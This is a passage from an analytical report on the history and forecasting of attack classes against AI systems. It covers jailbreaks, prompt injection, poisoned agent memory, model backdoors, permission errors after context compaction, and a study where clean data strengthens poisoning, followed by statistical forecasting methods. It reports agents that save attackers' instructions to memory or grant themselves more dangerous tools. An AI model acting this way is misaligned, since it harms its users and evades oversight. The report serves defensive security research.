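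The first two date from 2016. Researchers recovered secrets from a small language model in 2018 and from the much larger GPT-2 in 2020.

Jailbreaking became common with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse certain requests and released on 30 November 2022. Within days, users were exchanging prompts that got the model to answer such requests anyway, for example by asking it to play a character without rules.

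### How prompt injection came to light

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. To build a translation service, a developer wrote an instruction, added the customer's text after it and sent both to the model as one string.

On 3 May 2022 the AI security company Preamble told OpenAI that text in a GPT-3 prompt could override the prompt's instruction. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and kept its report private until 22 September.

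On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside publicly posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection and hoped for a similar remedy, in which the instruction and the text are supplied separately. But one OpenAI model that already took them separately was also vulnerable.

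The latency is two years and three months, and Preamble knew of the attack for the last four months of that period. The warning lead is blank because Preamble's report was private, so developers building on GPT-3 could not read it. Willison also linked to a "very recent" academic paper on the problem by Preamble, so the first public demonstration may be slightly earlier than Goodside's.

People used the attack on a real product four days after Goodside's posts. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

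These early cases were all direct prompt injection. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, just after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that used web pages to answer questions.

### When the attack became dangerous

The harm from an injected instruction depends on the model's tools. GPT-3 could only return text, so the usual result was a wrong or embarrassing answer. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT act on other services, and in 2025 coding agents that run commands on the user's own computer became common. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes a series of attacks on such agents by the researcher Johann Rehberger. In several, an agent with permission to write files changed its own settings and gave itself more dangerous tools.

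If the enabling condition were an agent with powerful tools, the latency would be negative, because researchers had demonstrated prompt injection before companies sold the products it most endangered. Prompt injection was therefore a known weakness that became more serious.

Criminals took longer than pranksters to use prompt injection. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose web page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in real use. Google searched archived copies of the public web and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of those it examined looked like experiments or pranks, and few used the better techniques researchers had published.

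Much of the hidden text aimed at AI isn't criminal. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services and confirmed about 15,400 injections. In the main sample, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Their most common template was an instruction for models to return random numbers. When Khodayari and colleagues tested such pages on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. It fell to about 1% or less when the models' input included the page's structure.

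Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a campaign clearly aimed at theft. A website posing as software documentation told visiting agents to buy a $3 licence. In a sandbox with no real money, 4 of 26 models paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, so these may have come from other scams. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

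The exploitation lag for prompt injection is four days if a prank on a start-up's bot counts as an attack, and three years and three months if only criminal use counts. It is longer still if only successful criminal use counts, since neither Unit 42 nor Zscaler identifies an agent that was tricked by these pages outside a test.

### The agent attacks of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) brings together four pieces of research:

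- Manifold Security found that any browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's email. Manifold told Anthropic in May, and the flaw was still there eight releases later.
- Another team emailed a victim whose inbox was connected to an agent. In more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without warning the user.
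- Staff at the security company Semgrep planted a backdoor in a freely available model with ten training examples, for less than £75. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole.
- PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector gained four tools that can destroy data.

The Next Web argues that in all four, the model works properly and the failure lies in what surrounds it. This describes the forged clicks and the connectors well. It doesn't fit Semgrep's backdoor, which is in the model, and it only partly fits the email attack, since the model itself saved a stranger's instructions.

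In all four cases, the system accepts something from outside without checking where it came from or whether it has changed. That observation is useful to a designer, but it is too broad to be an enabling condition because the attacks need different defenses, such as verifying clicks to stop forged ones and inspecting models to find backdoors.

The email attack belongs to a wider group that targets agents' memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an attacker can write to an agent's memory and nine weaknesses that make this possible. Cisco poisoned the memory of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so that the agent gave users insecure advice, and Anthropic changed the product in response. Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned* reports that Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts at memory poisoning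 by 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026.

Memory poisoning lasts longer than ordinary prompt injection, but when the planted text is an instruction, it is prompt injection in a new setting. A model that never followed instructions in the text it reads would not follow a planted one, either when saving it or when loading it later. A planted false fact works differently, because the model only has to rely on an unverified record, a problem older than prompt injection.

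The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how Zenity Labs used an altered link to create an agent under an employee's account in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. The agent had the employee's permissions and checked the attacker's inbox for instructions every five minutes. Zenity calls this both a new class of attack and an evolution of cross-site request forgery. Under the test, the second description is right, because a complete fix for request forgery would have stopped the link from creating the agent.

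### Who said what after a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software that operates a long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of the conversation with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction can defeat an authoriser, a security program that reads the user's request and works out which actions the agent may take.

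In all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. An authoriser that reads the summary will therefore treat anything copied into it from a document as the user's own words. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction that contains an order to pay the attacker. The authoriser blocks the payment because the user never asked for it. After compaction, the summary lists the payment as unfinished work, and the authoriser allows it.

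In a harder test, the user first said whom to pay. A forged notice then stated a different account number as fact, with no hidden instruction, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When the authoriser worked from a leading model's summary, it allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed the payment when it worked from the user's own words.

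Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Suppose an authoriser sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote each part. Let *p*(genuine) be the chance that it accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the attacker imitates a genuine notice exactly, TV is 0 and the authoriser must accept both equally often. The leading models often flagged injected orders, which genuine notices don't contain, but rarely flagged injected data.

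The experiments depend on one change to the authoriser, Progent. It normally sets its permissions once per session, but the researchers made it set them again for each request because agents completed only 12% of later tasks with the original design, compared with 68% with the modified one.

The surrounding software labels the summary as the user's message, so separating instructions from data inside the model would not prevent this error. The error is therefore not prompt injection, but it isn't a new class of attack either. Accepting a message without verifying its sender is a very old mistake, and the proposed remedy, a cryptographic tag on everything the user actually wrote, is also old.

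### Poison that needs clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison, when it would normally be expected to weaken it.

Researchers told a small model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the first 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect.

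Other researchers had already documented that number lists can pass on a habit between models that share the same starting point, though how this happens is a separate question. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help training link German to the name Michael. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training on them alone cannot separate the two. It tends to link German to the task instead, and no German appears when somebody later asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation for the German.

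The effect also appeared when no model had written the poisoned data. The researchers added a white patch to pictures of some handwritten digits and labelled them as sevens. A classifier trained on these poisoned examples mistook other patched digits for sevens 9.8% of the time, and adding clean examples raised this to 60.5%. In a test closer to real harm, training on examples of cheating on a task produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the examples were used alone and 15.7% when they were mixed with other data.

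This is still training-data poisoning, since a model that learned nothing from outsiders' data would be safe. But it weakens the precaution of training a test model on a suspect dataset alone. A company could find nothing wrong with the test model, then create the backdoor by adding the dataset to its clean data. The language experiments used only small models, and one of them learned German from a large enough poisoned set without any clean data.

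### Seven classes, three of them disputed

| Attack | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Evasion, including deep networks | New class |
| Training-data poisoning, including the November 2026 form | New class |
| Backdoored models from a supplier | New class, disputed |
| Membership inference and training-data extraction | One new class |
| Model extraction | New class |
| Jailbreaks | New class, disputed |
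| Prompt injection, direct and indirect | New class, disputed |
| Poisoned agent memory | Prompt injection in a new setting |
| Forged clicks, rogue agents from a link | Forged requests in a new setting |
| Permission errors after compaction | Unverified sender in a new setting |

Membership inference and training-data extraction count as one class of attack because a model that kept no trace of individual examples would resist both. Backdoors planted through training data count as poisoning, so the separate entry covers only tampering by a supplier before it hands over the model.

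A model with hidden harmful behavior resembles a Trojan horse, a program that looks ordinary but has a hidden harmful function. It arguably belongs to a separate class of attack, because experts can take a program apart to see what it does but cannot yet do this reliably with a model. However, customers could stop both attacks the same way, by refusing programs and models from strangers.

Jailbreaking could be counted as a form of evasion, since a refusal is also a learned decision that an altered input can change. It stays separate here because a model may correctly recognise a harmful request and still comply, if its training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse. The dispute over prompt injection is the same as the earlier one about confused deputies.

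The main count is seven new classes. Merging all three disputed ones into older classes would leave four.

### The dates together

Spam filters based on machine learning were common by about 2003. By about 2015, cloud companies were selling predictions from machine-learning models, and developers were sharing trained models. The first demonstrations listed for backdoors, data leaks and model extraction come from the usual accounts and still need checking against the original papers. Dashes mark missing dates.

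| Class | E | W | D | U | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | about 2003 | – | 2004 | by 2005 | none |
| Training-data poisoning | about 2003 | 2006 | 2006 | 2016 | none |
| Backdoored models | about 2015 | – | 2017 | – | none |
| Training-data leaks | about 2015 | – | 2016 | – | 2019, at a cost in accuracy |
| Model extraction | about 2015 | – | 2016 | – | none |
| Jailbreaks | 2022 | – | December 2022 | December 2022 | none |
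| Prompt injection | 2020 | – | September 2022 | September 2022 | none inside the model |

The 2019 defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. Google released public tools for it that year.

The exploitation lags are zero for jailbreaks, four days for prompt injection, at most about a year for evasion and ten years for poisoning. The median is about six months, compared with at most 13 months for ordinary software, though both figures are uncertain. If only criminal use counts, the AI record has just two lags, about one year for evasion and more than three years for prompt injection.

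The dashes are weak evidence that nobody has used the other attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only ten visible incident reports in one database of AI vulnerabilities. Another database held 1,366 incidents, but these included car crashes and wrongful arrests as well as attacks, and contributors often left the classification fields empty.

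### Real speed-up or right truncation

The seven latencies are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 years. Their median is 1 year, compared with 11 for ordinary software, and leaving out the three disputed classes doesn't change the AI median. At face value, these medians imply that people find new classes of attack on AI about ten times faster than on ordinary software.

Part of the difference is right truncation. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so no attack that depends on it can yet show a latency of more than six years. The size of this effect can be estimated by supposing that attacks on AI really take as long to find as the ordinary ones did, 11.2 years on average, with the same chance of discovery every year. If a feature has been in use for *w* years and the true average is *m*, the delays short enough to have ended by now average

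*m* − *w* / (e^(*w*/*m*) − 1)

Assuming no speed-up, this gives 7.8 years for features from 2003, 4.6 for those from 2015, 2.7 for GPT-3 and 1.9 for models trained to refuse. The average across the seven classes would then be 4.9 years, but the actual average is 1.4. On these dates, truncation explains about 6.3 years of the 9.8-year gap between AI and ordinary software, and the other 3.5 could be a real speed-up.

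A speed-up is plausible because anyone with a web browser can experiment on a chatbot, and since 2004 there have been researchers whose job is to attack new kinds of model. Programmers who wanted to test an overflow in the 1970s had neither such easy access nor researchers dedicated to the problem.

But the result depends on the start dates. Banks were using neural networks to detect card fraud by about 1992, and criminals had a reason to fool them. Google offered a prediction service from 2010. If latencies are counted from 1992 for evasion and poisoning, and from 2010 for data leaks and model extraction, they become 0, 2, 2, 6, 6, 12 and 14 years. The speed-up then disappears, because the average is 6.0 years and truncation alone would give 5.8.

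The later dates are closer to the products that researchers attacked, so some speed-up is more likely than none. A forecaster should still use a typical latency of one to six years for AI rather than one year, and should not treat a feature as safe just because it has gone three years without a new class of attack.

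## How to estimate the chance of a new class

The AI record contains seven new classes of attack in the 23 years from the end of 2003 to the end of 2026, or about one every three years. A forecaster can turn that count into a probability for next year with a short formula. The probability depends much more on what counts as a class than on the details of the formula.

### From a count to a probability

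If new classes appear independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance that none appears in the next *h* years is e^(−λ*h*). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster averages this chance over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better.

The weights need a starting point, known as a prior. The usual choice is a Gamma distribution, Gamma(*a*, *b*), which acts like a memory of *a* earlier events in *b* years. Gamma(1/2, 0) amounts to half an event in no time at all, so it adds very little to the real data. After *K* classes in *T* years it becomes Gamma(*K* + 1/2, *T*), and the averaging gives

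P(at least one new class in *h* years) = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *h*))^(*K* + 1/2)

With eight classes in twelve years (invented figures), the chance of another within a year is 1 − (12/13)^8.5, or about 49%. The AI record has seven classes in 23 years, which gives 1 − (23/24)^7.5, or 27%, within a year and 77% within five. If the three disputed classes belong to older ones, *K* falls to four, and the chance becomes 17% within a year and 59% within five.

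Seven events give only a rough estimate of the rate. A 90% range for the AI record is from about one new class every two years to one every six.

The choice of prior matters only when the record is nearly empty. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) start from a Gamma(0, 0) prior because the result then doesn't depend on whether time is measured in years or months. If nothing has happened yet, that prior gives a first event no chance, so they add one imaginary event. Their version gives 51% instead of 49% after eight classes in twelve years, and 7.7% instead of 3.9% after none. They warn that the imaginary event makes the rule's estimates too high where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

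They also advise leaving the first known event out of the count when the record begins with it, because such a record was bound to contain it. The AI window opens just before the first attack on a spam filter, in 2004. Starting in 2004 and leaving out that attack lowers the estimated chance of a new class next year from 27% to 25%.

### Three ways the count misleads

The formula assumes that events are independent, but the seven AI classes came in three bursts. Two followed the spread of learned spam filters, three followed cloud prediction services and shared models, and two followed large language models. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the same problem with butterflies. Members of a species cluster together, so treating each day's catch as independent is more plausible than treating each butterfly as independent. If each burst counts as one event, the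 AI record has three events, and the chance of another burst starting next year is 14%.

A list of attacks can also grow when no new class has appeared. As an extreme example, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, wrote a 622-line program that starts with eleven flaws of eleven types and writes a module with five more flaws each time it runs. They argue that each flaw qualifies for its own number under the CVE Program's rules, but all the later flaws belong to the original eleven types. Counting types instead of flaws helps, though counts of types also vary. *Vulnerability Abundance* puts the number of types in MITRE's catalogue at 1,447, while MITRE's own count is 956.

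The third problem is that the rate changes. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that the mix of flaws shifts with the languages programmers use and the kinds of software they write. If programmers moved away from C, for example, memory errors would become rarer and injection flaws would make up a larger share. New classes similarly depend on new enabling conditions, which have not arrived at a steady pace.

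| How the forecaster counts | Classes | Years | Chance of a new class in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 7 | 23 | 27% |
| Disputed classes merged | 4 | 23 | 17% |
| Each burst as one event | 3 | 23 | 14% |
| Japan's list of AI attacks | 11 | 23 | 39% |
| NIST's list of AI attacks | 23 | 23 | 63% |
| Since the start of 2016 | 5 | 11 | 38% |
| Since the end of 2022 | 0 | 4 | 11% |

The two lists give high figures because they split single classes into several entries and because the table assumes that every entry dates from the same 23 years. The last two rows show that the choice of start date can make the estimate high or low. Both dates look reasonable, but anyone choosing between them has already seen where the events fall. The whole record is a safer basis for the main forecast, and the other rows indicate how wrong that forecast could be.

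### Classes missing from a sample of reports

Another kind of data is a set of incident reports, each assigned to a class. If many classes appear only once, others are probably missing from the sample. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species they missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing.

Let *n* be the number of reports, *f*₁ the number of classes with exactly one report and *f*₂ the number with exactly two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report belongs to a class outside the sample is

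*f*₁ / *n*

We can see why by removing one report and treating it as the next to arrive. Its class is new only if no other report shares it, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* reports. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

The number of missing classes is harder to estimate because there could be any number of extremely rare ones. Chao's formula, known as Chao1, gives a minimum:

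missing classes ≥ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

The minimum is close to the true value when the rare classes are about equally common, and too low when some are much rarer than others.

Suppose 200 reports include six classes seen once and three seen twice. The estimated chance that the next report describes an unseen class is 6/200, or 3%, so a forecaster should expect to read about 33 more reports to find one. The estimated minimum number of unseen classes is 6²/(2 × 3), or 6.

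The Good–Turing estimate of 3% is much less sensitive to small changes in the counts than Chao's minimum of 6. If one of the classes seen twice had been seen only once, the estimate would be 3.5% and the minimum would be 12. If one of the classes seen once had been seen again, they would be 2.5% and 3. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) shows that the Good–Turing estimate overstates the unseen share on average, but here only by about 0.015 percentage points. Chance is a far larger source of error. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/*n*, which for 200 reports guarantees only that the typical error is below about seven percentage points.

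*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with an even smaller sample of fifteen answers from a language model to the same question. The answers fell into six groups, three of them seen once and two seen twice. In the example, 21 other possible answers had not appeared, each with a 1% chance. Good–Turing estimates the unseen share at 20%, close to the true 21%. Chao's minimum is 2.25 missing answers, which is correct as a minimum but, as an estimate, is only about a ninth of the true number.

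Neither formula looks far ahead. The Good–Toulmin formula predicts how many new classes will appear if the sample grows by a further *t* times its present size:

*t* × *f*₁ − *t*² × *f*₂ + *t*³ × *f*₃ − …

Eriksson recommends the formula only up to about *t* = 1, which doubles the sample. Beyond that, the later terms outweigh the earlier ones. At *t* = 3, a single class with ten reports would subtract 3^10, or 59,049, from the prediction.

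These estimates also cover only what the sampling method can find. Böhme compares a testing tool to a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The estimates assume that the chance of drawing each species stays roughly constant, which isn't true if the searcher learns along the way. In one test, Böhme predicted that a fuzzer would reach 72% of an image-processing program in the next five minutes, but it reached 83% because it had used an earlier find to get at new parts.

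Forecasters should also count incidents of attacks on AI rather than reports of them, because one incident can produce several reports. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the 1,366 incidents in one database came from 5,499 reports. If four newspapers cover the only known case of an attack, a forecaster who counts reports will record its class four times instead of once, and so will underestimate the chance of an unseen class. Even when the forecaster counts incidents, the 3% is not the chance that somebody invents a new class, because "unseen" classes include any that are missing from this sample, such as one that researchers demonstrated years ago but criminals have never used.

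### How long a feature goes unattacked

The rate formula covers the whole field. To forecast attacks on one feature, such as an agent's long-term memory, a forecaster needs a survival curve. This curve shows the share of features that nobody has attacked in a new way after one year of wide use, after two years, and so on.

The best data would come from a list of features that somebody drew up before knowing what happened to them. Suppose the list has twenty features, and over ten years researchers find new classes of attack on three of them, after two, five and eight years. The average of those three times is five years, which is far too short for the whole group because it leaves out the other seventeen features. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a feature goes ten years without a new class of attack. It multiplies together the fractions of features that remained unaffected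 at each discovery: 19/20 × 18/19 × 17/18, or 85%. If the chance of a discovery is the same every year, the estimated average time to discovery is the features' total time at risk, 185 years, divided by the three discoveries, or about 62 years.

Nobody has such a list for AI, and the existing record is right-truncated, meaning that it omits every feature nobody has attacked yet. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) contrasts truncation with censoring, in which doctors follow people from infection and those without symptoms stay in the data with an incomplete delay.

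Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review a way to correct for truncation by running the Kaplan–Meier method backwards, from the longest delay to the shortest. For each latency of *j* years, let *D*ⱼ be the number of features with exactly that latency. Let *M*ⱼ be the number with that latency or a shorter one, counting only features that have been in use for at least *j* years. The estimated share of latencies no longer than *t* is then the product of

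1 − *D*ⱼ / *M*ⱼ

over every *j* greater than *t*. Features too young to have shown a latency of *j* years drop out of that step.

The correction makes a difference if all twelve dated latencies, five from ordinary software and seven from AI, are pooled. Null pointers had a latency of twenty years. Only seven of the twelve features are old enough to count at the twenty-year step, so the factor there is 6/7 instead of 11/12.

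| Latency in years | Features counted | Factor | Estimated share with a shorter latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 16 | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
| 11 | 8 | 7/8 | 63% |
| 9 | 7 | 6/7 | 54% |

Four of the twelve latencies in the raw list, or 33%, are longer than three years. The correction raises this share to 46%. The correction treats old and new technology as one process, which is doubtful, but it shows how much the young features distort the raw list.

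The same correction changes nothing when applied to the AI record alone. The longest latency is three years and even the youngest feature has been in use for four, so no feature drops out at any step. The record can still be biased because, as Seaman and colleagues explain, such data can't be used to estimate what share of delays are longer than the longest one the sample could contain. Only two of the seven AI features have been in use for more than eleven years, so the record provides very little evidence about latencies of twelve years and none about latencies of thirty.

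A smooth curve fitted to the short latencies will also produce a figure for the long ones, but a good fit over the first few years is no evidence that this figure is right. There may be two groups, one that researchers break almost at once and another that takes decades. The combined list looks a little like that, with no latencies between three and nine years.

The bias is large enough to matter in practice. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the average time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms, using cases up to 20 January 2020. The estimate was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. Data from three weeks later gave a corrected estimate of 4.84 days. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of ten days instead of fourteen.

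The error is worst when new cases are multiplying and delays are long. Charniga and colleagues report that it can then cut the estimated average by up to half. These conditions may hold for AI, where new features enter wide use every year. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected figures side by side.

### Measuring time in search effort

Years are only a stand-in for the amount of searching people do, and AI has increased the amount done per year. The alternative is an effort clock, which measures time in units of the searching done in an ordinary year before AI. The formulas stay the same, but *T*, *h* and the latencies are in units of effort.

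Suppose the median latency for some kind of feature is eight years at the old level of effort. If effort rises tenfold and stays there, the same amount of work takes a tenth of the time, so the median falls to about ten months. If the chance of discovery per unit of effort is constant, the chance of an attack within a year rises from 8% to 58%.

This step is valid only when the extra effort goes into the same kind of search, and that search could already have found the attack. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this with almost three hundred programs. Finding the same flaws in half the time took twice as many machines, which is consistent with the effort clock. But this result was almost guaranteed, because they simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times and assumed that the machines would share their finds instantly.

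Their more informative result is that finding each additional new flaw in the same time took exponentially more machines, because the easy ones had already been found. If each new flaw requires twice as many machines, ten times as many will find only about three more. With ten times the effort, it can therefore be right to divide the median time for one attack that is within reach by ten, but it is wrong to multiply the yearly rate of new classes by ten. Applied to the AI record, that multiplication would put the chance of a new class next year at 93%.

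The step also fails if part of the delay isn't spent searching. Suppose a feature's eight-year delay consists of three years before suitable test equipment exists and five years of searching. Ten times the effort shortens only the search, to half a year, so the total delay is 3.5 years.

More searching doesn't help either if the method has stopped finding flaws. In the models from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the simplest fuzzers stop finding flaws in a product after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding them ten years later. Running ten times as many simple fuzzers would mostly repeat earlier searches.

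For new classes, the earlier rule of counting a year of heavy AI search as two ordinary years is a better starting point than counting it as ten. It shortens an eight-year median to four years. The plausible range is one to five ordinary years, which puts the median between eight years and about nineteen months. If 2027 counts as two years in the rate formula, the chance of a new class rises from 27% to 46%.

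### A straight line through eleven dates

Rushing, Umeokolo and Xu (2025), in *Towards Proactive Defense Against Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, tried to predict the year of the next innovation that would help people manipulate others online. They gave ChatGPT 1,537 expert responses to a 2016 survey, asked it for the innovations mentioned and filtered the results by hand. Their final list has eleven, from email in 1971 to AI-generated media in 2017. They then fitted a straight line to the running total *Y* in year *X*:

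*Y* = −460.5 + 0.2336 × *X*

The line reaches twelve in 2022.28, so the paper predicted the next innovation around then. It cites Ameca, a humanoid robot that appeared in 2021, as confirmation.

The line fits well, explaining about 91% of the variation in the total, but this is weak evidence of a pattern. A running total can only go up, so a straight line will usually fit it fairly well. The gaps between the innovations vary widely, from zero to eleven years. Rushing and colleagues also list predicted dates of 2021.6, 2026.2, 2030.8 and 2035.4. These match a simpler method, repeatedly adding the average gap of 4.6 years to 2017, but they don't match the line.

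The confirmation is even weaker. They chose the robot after the predicted date had passed, and it scored nine on a scale they had designed, the minimum needed to qualify. They acknowledge that their choice of innovations is subjective and that people have not widely used such robots for manipulation.

Eleven dates can support an average rate and a wide range for the next event, but not a prediction to two decimal places of a year. The first innovation is left out because the record starts with it, which leaves ten in 46 years. At that rate, the formula gives a 66% chance of another within five years of 2017, so a new innovation by 2022 would have been likely even if the line had no predictive value. The same formula gives an 80% range for the next innovation from the second half of 2017 to 2028.

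### Wording a forecast so that it can fail

The humanoid robot could count as a success because nobody had written down in advance what would count. "There will soon be a new kind of attack on AI agents" has the same defect. A forecast that can fail has to settle five things before anyone knows the answer:

- **Class.** The attack must still work if every class known on 31 December 2026 had a complete fix. The forecast should include the list of known classes.
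- **System.** The target is an AI model or agent that members of the public could buy or download on the day of the demonstration.
- **Evidence.** A public description exists, and either the maker has confirmed the attack or an unconnected group has reproduced it.
- **Deadline.** The demonstration appears between 1 January and 31 December 2027. Judging takes place on 30 June 2028, because specialists may need time to agree on whether a class is new.
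- **Judge.** Three named security researchers who have not seen the forecasts decide by majority. If they can't reach a decision, the answer is no.

For that question, 27% is a reasonable forecast. It could be lower because past classes came in clusters, or higher because AI search is growing. Requiring confirmation lowers it slightly, since some real attacks won't be confirmed by the judging date.

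### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The AI record allows one test of the rate formula. At the end of 2022, the record contained seven classes in 19 years, so the formula would have given a 76% chance of at least one more by the end of 2026. By this report's count, none appeared. The forecast's Brier score is therefore 0.76², or 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But a forecast of 76% should fail about a quarter of the time, and specialists may still decide that some attack from those years was a new class. The starting date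 also happened to raise the forecast, because two classes had just appeared.

It takes many questions to tell from Brier scores which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance is 30% on every question, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 20%. The first forecaster's score will be better by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

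One question a year is too few to show which forecaster is better. Forecasters should therefore also predict smaller events that will be settled within months, such as whether a maker will confirm a particular attack or whether criminals will use a technique that researchers have already shown. The questions should cover different products and different classes of attack, because the answers to fifty questions about the same product may all depend on one event.

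## How to name likely attacks before they are found

A 27% chance of a new class of attack in 2027 doesn't tell a defender what to look for. The design of a product gives better clues, because every known class exploits something the designers assumed, often without writing it down. A forecaster can search for those assumptions in four steps:

1. List every input the agent acts on. Include things that few people think of as inputs, such as the date, error messages, the agent's own saved notes and the descriptions of its tools.
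2. For each input, write down the assumption the design makes about it, as a sentence that could be false. "The date is correct" is one.
3. Find an older class of attack that broke the same assumption. Ask whether a complete fix for that class would also protect the agent.
4. Look for the signals that came before past discoveries, such as design warnings, odd malfunctions, partial results that converge and cheaper experiments.

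If the older fix would protect the agent, the attack belongs to an old class in a new setting. Otherwise, it may belong to a new class.

It helps to take the list in step 1 from outside the literature on attacks. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. They found no counterpart for 65, mostly protections, and only 11 counterparts that worked in essentially the same way. One of the 116 was the system clock. Existing catalogues of attacks on agents had no category for time, yet an agent may use the date to decide whether a certificate has expired or whether a ban on software changes has ended.

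Li and colleagues then tested three coding agents. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because an agent that can run commands checks the computer's clock. But the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, so the suspected weakness was real but narrower than it first looked. Most of the 116 verdicts had no such test, and 84 rest only on analysis of the products' design and documentation. A list made this way contains suspected weaknesses that someone still has to test.

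### Older patterns that transfer

Buffer overflows and SQL injection both worked because control and data shared one channel. *Agentic AI Security*, an essay of March 2026, compares today's agents to Real Mode, an early mode of Intel processors in which any instruction could overwrite anything in memory. The comparison helps predict attacks but is a poor guide to fixes, because a model has no separate place for commands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre raises the same objection to the analogy with SQL injection.

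The confused deputy is a bigger problem when agents work in chains. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one department's agent follows an instruction in an attachment and requests a refund. A second agent grants it because the request came from the department's agent. Checking the second agent's permissions would not prevent this, because it is allowed to give refunds.

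Another old pattern is the gap between check and use. A program checks that a file is safe and then opens it, and an attacker swaps the file in between. In ordinary software the gap may last a fraction of a second, but an agent can work on one task for hours. Li and colleagues found that an agent that reads a file, works on it and writes it back will overwrite any newer version unless its tool compares the two versions first. Only one product's file-writing tool made that comparison. These overwrites are accidental, but an attacker who knows about the gap can time a change to exploit it.

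AI services may have timing side channels too. If a service saves its work on earlier text, it can answer faster when a new request begins with the same text, and the speed may show what another customer asked. Side channels leak information through what a system gives out, so the list in step 1 also needs to include anything an outsider can measure.

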